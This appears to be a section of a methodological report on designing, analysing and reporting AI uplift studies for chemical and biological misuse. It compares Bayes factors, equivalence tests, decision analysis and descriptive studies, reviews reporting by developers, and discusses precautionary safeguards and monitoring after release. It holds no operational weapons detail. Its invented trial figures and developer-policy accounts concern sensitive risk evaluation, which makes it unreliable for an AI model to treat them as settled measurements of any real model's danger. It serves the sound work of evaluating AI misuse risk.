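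The Bayes factor is meant to separate the evidence in the data from researchers' prior beliefs. It measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and equals the odds after the study divided by the odds before it. In the small trial, the sceptic's odds against material uplift fell from about 43 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The Bayes factor is therefore about 2 in favour of material uplift, which is weak evidence but supports the opposite conclusion from the 95% announcement.

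*A new Bayesian two-sample t-test for effect size estimation under uncertainty* (2019) warns that Bayes factors are highly sensitive to the prior, while Bayesian estimates typically are not. Suppose researchers test whether the small trial shows equivalence within 10 points either way. With a flat prior from −50 to +50 points, the Bayes factor in favour of equivalence is 1.7. With a flat prior from −100 to +100, it is 3.8, above the threshold of 3 that many researchers use. Yet the posterior probability of equivalence is about 30% in both cases. The wider prior raises the Bayes factor because it gives more weight to huge differences that the data rule out, so the alternative to equivalence fits the data worse.

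Some advocates also hope that Bayes factors can establish equivalence with fewer participants. Linde and colleagues recommended them in 2021 after simulations in which TOST rarely succeeded in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations but adjusted the Bayesian methods to have the same maximum chance of wrongly declaring equivalence as the frequentist tests. The Bayes factor, the ROPE rule and a frequentist test designed for small samples then performed almost identically. Keeping the maximum chance of a false claim at 5% required a Bayes factor threshold between 4 and 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior, whereas Linde and colleagues had used 3 and 10. Much of the apparent reduction in sample size came from accepting more false claims of equivalence. A developer that switches to Bayes factors should therefore report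 how often its rule would declare equivalence for a model whose uplift equals the margin.

### Acting without a verdict

Decision analysis lets a developer choose precautions by comparing the cost of each with the harm it is expected to prevent, without first deciding whether uplift is "material". The FDA's draft also allows for this approach, describing criteria that minimise the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones.

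Suppose the developer in the small trial can add safeguards for $1 million a year, including the cost of refusing legitimate users, and that they would prevent 80% of the harm from uplift. It estimates that 100 people a year would try to acquire the hazardous skill, that one in 10,000 of those who succeed would carry out an attack, and that an attack would do $10 billion of damage. With the open prior, the expected uplift is 16 points, so the expected harm per year is

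0.16 × 100 × 1/10,000 × $10 billion = $16 million

The safeguards would prevent $12.8 million of this harm for $1 million, so they are clearly worth having even though the trial's p-value is about 0.2. Even the sceptic, who thinks material uplift is very unlikely, should want them, because an expected uplift of 2.2 points still implies $1.8 million of preventable harm.

The calculation also gives the value of another trial. The safeguards are worth their cost if the true uplift is above 1.25 points, and under the open prior there is about a 12% chance that it is lower. In that case, a perfect trial would save the developer up to $1 million a year. That averages out to about $120,000 a year across all cases, far less than the $1.9 million that Active Site's laboratory trial cost. If the trial would inform only this decision, the developer should add the safeguards without running it.

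### When the harm estimates are guesses

The result depends on numbers that nobody knows. The next table varies only the chance that a person who acquires the skill carries out an attack.

| Chance of an attack | Harm prevented a year, open prior | Harm prevented a year, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $12.8 million | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.3 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $0.1 million | $0.02 million |

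The safeguards cost $1 million, so in the second row the decision depends on the prior, and in the third they aren't worth it under either prior. A developer can't determine from an uplift study which row applies to it.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are so common for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because rare, severe events lack the reliable estimates needed to set a threshold for the risk itself. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks down the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into parameters, as a decision analyst would, but rates AI's future effect on them in phrases such as "likely or probable" and "realistic possibility". Those ratings may be as precise as the evidence allows, but a developer can't calculate expected harm from them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)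 similarly argues in words that "expected harm from known misalignment is low".

A developer that releases a model without safeguards is also assuming something about the chance of an attack, and decision analysis writes that assumption down so that others can challenge it. But a single figure for expected harm gives a false impression of precision, and a developer could choose inputs that favour release. It would be better to publish the break-even point, so that critics can argue about whether the chance of an attack is above or below it. Here, with the open prior, the safeguards are worthwhile unless that chance is below about one in 128,000.

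### The case for description

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, reject formal testing. After watching volunteers work through the procedure, they concluded that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They add that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer.

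They would instead divide a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, and record the number and type of mistakes in each. Observers' notes on how people use the model would be as important as the success rates. In the pilot, observers noted that people found video and voice distracting and that o1's long answers slowed them down. The model also confused people by inventing details about laboratory equipment, which suggested that having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating it could be a safeguard.

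The best argument for this approach is that descriptions may stay useful longer than success rates, which soon apply only to outdated models. If researchers know where people got stuck, they can test each new model on the same problems. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose building such tests from a few large studies. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial did something similar by checking 2026 models for the mistakes that had misled participants, which a success rate alone could not have revealed.

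Differences between people are a reason for larger samples, and they can mislead observers as easily as statisticians. Suppose observers record 20 kinds of mistake, and one person in five makes each kind, whether or not they use AI. With five people per group, each kind has about a 9% chance of appearing in at least two people with AI and nobody without it. One or two of the 20 would probably show this pattern by chance, and observers might blame the AI.

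Romero-Severson and colleagues also need some notion of statistical power. They suggest giving AI to about as many people as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, they would recruit 100 people, reasoning that researchers want to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%.

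### Thresholds that force a yes or no

The claim that nobody faces a go/no-go decision is harder to defend. A developer has to decide whether to add safeguards before releasing a model, and its safety framework usually ties that decision to a capability threshold. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov et al., 2026) describes 16 studies, based on interviews with their researchers. Seven of the studies were meant to help assess worst-case misuse. The interviewees described many of the same difficulties as the Los Alamos team, but the paper reports that decision-makers increasingly rely on such studies when deciding whether to deploy a model. If researchers provide only a description, someone else will turn it into a yes or no, probably without stating a margin or an error rate.

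Anthropic's experience partly supports the Los Alamos view. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by the employee who led the policy's redesign, describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. More than nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities at the next thresholds, because the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown if models had them.

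Anthropic has since dropped that unilateral commitment. In its current policy, the company says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks developers for a "strong argument" instead. Descriptions of how people succeed and fail can be an important part of such an argument. But the policy still links thresholds to safeguards, so the company has to decide whether each threshold has been passed.

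A small descriptive study can inform that decision if its authors are candid about its limits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what an uplift study does and doesn't have enough statistical power to show, especially when limited resources keep the sample small. The Los Alamos team could follow this advice and still report all its observations.

### Where the approaches agree

None of these approaches would treat the small trial's p-value of 0.2 as evidence that the model gives no uplift. The trial is inconclusive under both a margin test and the ROPE rule. The Bayes factor slightly favours material uplift, and the decision analysis supports safeguards if its cost estimates are roughly right. An observer in the Los Alamos tradition would ask how the nine people with the model succeeded and where the other 16 got stuck.

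These approaches also need some judgement about how much uplift matters. Bayesian researchers make it when they choose a margin or a region of practical equivalence. In decision analysis, it follows from the costs. The 1.25-point break-even in the example is in effect a margin, and it is much stricter than the 10 points used to judge the same trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues would start from an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker and what they have to achieve.

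## Reporting the result and acting on an inconclusive one

Several studies in earlier sections are hard to judge because their reports leave out a small fact, such as what a "±" means, how many experts set the baseline or how many tests a correction covers. To check a claim about experts or uplift, a reader needs the type of claim, the margin and the reason for it, and the date the researchers registered their plan. The reader also needs the number and qualifications of the participants, the confidence interval, the study's power and any changes to the plan.

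Medical researchers use a reporting checklist called CONSORT, which has had an extension for noninferiority and equivalence trials since 2006. Piaggio, Elbourne and colleagues revised the extension in 2012 (EQUATOR Network, *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials*, 2013). Two documents on AI address some of the same topics. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks (tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks), and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers uplift studies.

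| Item | CONSORT extension | STREAM | 2026 trial guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | In the title | Conclusion about capability and risk | In the abstract |
| Margin | Size and reason | Scores that would rule a capability in or out, with a reason | Smallest difference of practical importance |
| Registration | Registry and number | Whether the developer registered its interpretation beforehand | Registry link and date |
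| Participants | How they compare with those in earlier trials | Experts' number, qualifications and recruitment | Expertise and familiarity with AI |
| Interval | One- or two-sided, ideally plotted against the margin | For the model and the experts separately | For the effect |
| Power | Sample size calculated from the margin | Only in its advice on uplift studies | Calculation in advance |
| Changes to the plan | With reasons | Changes to the registered interpretation | With reasons |

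Neither AI document is enough for a parity claim. In two of STREAM's model answers, an invented AI scores 47.3% (95% interval 42.1 to 52.5) and 15 invented experts average 62% (95% interval 51.7 to 72.3). If both scores came from the same test, a reader could calculate with 90% confidence that the AI is between about 5 and 24 points worse. With a 10-point margin, this result is inconclusive. A developer could follow every STREAM criterion without reporting an interval or a margin for the difference.

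In another of the model answers, a developer registers in advance that it would raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions held. One condition is an uplift of 30 percentage points or more among novices. This condition is clear, but it appears to refer to the observed uplift. The invented trial with 25 people per group found an uplift of 16 points, so it would not meet the condition, although the upper end of its interval was 37 points.

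The 2026 guidelines advise researchers who expect little or no effect to consider an equivalence test, and warn that a non-significant result does not imply that there is no effect. They also recommend the 0.005 threshold discussed earlier, so a report should give the error rate it used. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

Developers sometimes change their thresholds as well as their studies. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Readers need such a list because a model could be below one version of a threshold and above the next.

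Secrecy is rarely a good reason to leave these items out. STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous details if they show them to an outside body, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report. But a margin or a confidence interval would not help an attacker. The statistics of an invented study fit into one paragraph:

> This noninferiority study tested whether the model matches practising virologists on these 100 tasks. We registered the plan on 3 March, before testing began. We set the margin at 5 points, a fifth of the experts' lead over novices in a pilot study (taking that lead as 25 points, the lower end of its interval). Sixty virologists with at least five years of laboratory experience took part, which gave just over 80% power if the model and the experts were equal. The experts averaged 62% and the model 61%, a difference of −1 point (90% interval −4.2 to +2.2).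 We made one change to the plan, giving two experts extra time after a computer fault. Excluding those two experts does not change the conclusion.

### What developers leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared STREAM, which they had helped write, with the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it.

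Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one evaluation, another eight were only partly met by any, and seven were not met at all. Individual evaluations did much worse than this combined score. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but Google DeepMind's report never met more than five of 19.

All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no expert score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave an expert score but no labelled intervals. As a result, no single report contained enough information to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the model and expert scores. None of the developers specified what results would have changed their conclusions. This matters most when a result is inconclusive, because the developer can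 then present almost any finding as support for its decision.

Reed and colleagues also found a case where a test's format may have hidden a model's improvement. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test that asks for one correct answer. On SecureBio's harder version, which asks for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Even careful reviewers can describe such comparisons too loosely. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, they found Gemini ahead on three tests and "plausibly within the margin of error" on three others. But a margin of error depends on the amount of data, not on how large a difference matters. Without a stated limit on how large a difference still counts as a match, readers can't tell whether those three results are matches or inconclusive. The researchers also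 note that the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

Three reports from 2025 are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. But they examined only benchmarks, whose results Ho and Berg found the easiest to interpret. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other evaluations, Ho and Berg thought readers had too little information to tell what the results meant.

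A checklist alone may not change much. Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials*, checked 209 trial reports against the CONSORT extension. Of these, 94% defined a margin but only a quarter justified it, little better than in the review of trials from 2003 and 2004 mentioned earlier. AI developers who adopt a checklist could easily likewise state a margin in every report without explaining how they chose it.

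### Wording the result

The table below gives wording for five results, assuming a 5-point margin. The intervals are for the model's success rate minus the experts'. The full report should also name the test and describe the experts.

| Result | 90% interval | Permitted wording | Phrase to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | −3 to +9 | "The model matches these experts or is worse by less than 5 points" | "At least as good as experts" |
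| Falls short | −20 to −8 | "The model is worse than these experts by more than 5 points" | "The model is safe" |
| Equivalent | −4 to +3 | "The model and these experts differ by less than 5 points" | "Identical to experts" |
| Different but within the margin | −4 to −1 | "The model is slightly worse than these experts, by less than 5 points" | "Significantly worse than experts" |
| Inconclusive | −14 to +6 | "We can't tell whether the model matches these experts. It could be 14 points worse or 6 points better" | "No significant difference" or "on par with experts" |

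A difference within the margin can be called a "match" or "equivalence", but more specific wording is more useful. In an uplift study, "the model raised the success rate by less than 10 points" is better than "no uplift". If the study is inconclusive, the report should state the largest gain that the study could not rule out.

Developers still use the phrases in the last column. OpenAI's 2026 *GPT-5.6 August Update* says that GPT-5.6 Sol "performs comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" to an earlier ChatGPT model on most categories of disallowed content. These tests measure whether a model avoids producing harmful material, so a missed difference could mean that the newer model behaves worse. OpenAI stated what it meant by "comparably", but that definition is the error described in the first section.

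### Collecting more data

After an inconclusive result, a developer can collect more data, treat the model as having the capability, or release it and monitor how people use it.

Collecting more data is the best choice when it is cheap, as it usually is for model runs. But doubling the sample narrows the interval by only about 30%, and if the true difference is close to the margin, even a very large study may be inconclusive.

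Testing again after an inconclusive result raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model, as extra attempts do. A developer that plans in advance to double the sample and test a second time can keep the total chance at 5% by running each test at about the 3% level.

Time is the main obstacle for laboratory studies. Active Site's trial took more than a year, and developers now release new models every few months. A second such trial can inform decisions about later models, but the developer needs another basis for decisions about the current one.

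### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic chose to treat Claude Opus 4 as dangerous and released it with ASL-3 safeguards, although the model's uplift ratio in the planning trial was just below the company's limit. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards, which were meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, they included limits on outbound network traffic to help detect and prevent such theft. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 with its existing ASL-2 safeguards.

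Anthropic had started preparing ASL-3 safeguards before it needed them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but the company expected that later models might. Preparing early made precaution much more practical, since a developer that starts building safeguards only after an inconclusive result must either delay the release or go ahead without them.

Anthropic called its decision "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how the company distinguishes a model that has reached the threshold from one it treats as if it had. The commenter also wondered whether the provisional wording meant Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment.

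A formal finding may create obligations that a precaution does not. A provisional precaution can also last a long time. Anthropic had still not settled the question when Karnofsky wrote about it in 2026. A developer that takes a precaution should therefore announce which obligations it accepts, when it will review the decision and what evidence would lead it to remove the safeguards.

The sabotage risk reports discussed earlier, which Anthropic was writing by February 2026, are a similar but much less demanding precaution for its AI research threshold.

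### Releasing with monitoring

Monitoring after release works best for harms that a developer can notice early and reverse, and is much less useful for rare catastrophes. The first estimate in the earlier cost example amounts to one extra attack every 625 years, so a developer would learn almost nothing about the model from ten years without an attack.

The developer therefore has to look for attempted attacks rather than completed ones, for example by flagging suspicious requests. It should also decide before release what pattern of requests would lead it to restrict the model. Otherwise it may explain away each warning sign as it appears.

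A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this option, because it can't take copies back or see how people use them. It should therefore be more cautious about an inconclusive result than a company that keeps control of its model. Reflection AI did the opposite in November 2026, when it released Beam's weights despite the inconclusive trial described earlier. Its other reasons for the release may have been adequate, but the trial gave very little additional support.

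### Can a developer ever clear a model?

If an inconclusive result always counts against a model, developers may be unable to clear any model. No study can eliminate uncertainty, suitable experts are scarce, and a long trial may finish after the model is obsolete. Every new model would then need safeguards permanently, whether or not it was dangerous. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 supports this concern somewhat, since even a well-funded company could not get a conclusive result.

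But the standard only requires a developer to show that the uplift is smaller than the margin, not that it is zero. If 20% of people can do a task without the model and the model adds nothing, a trial with 198 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point gain. At Active Site's cost per participant, that trial would cost about $5 million, and one with a 5-point margin would cost about $20 million. Tasks done at a computer should be much cheaper to test.

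Weak models can pass without a trial of that size. STREAM points out that a model that does badly on a very easy test probably lacks the harder capability too, provided that the evaluators tried properly to get its best performance. A model that does well on such tests needs more evidence, and it should fail if it gives people material uplift.

The objection is strongest for models close to the margin and for capabilities that only a few experts have. In these cases, there may be no affordable study that could clear the model, and the developer will have to weigh the consequences of each possible mistake. It can defend a decision to release the model on those grounds, as long as it doesn't describe the study as evidence of safety.
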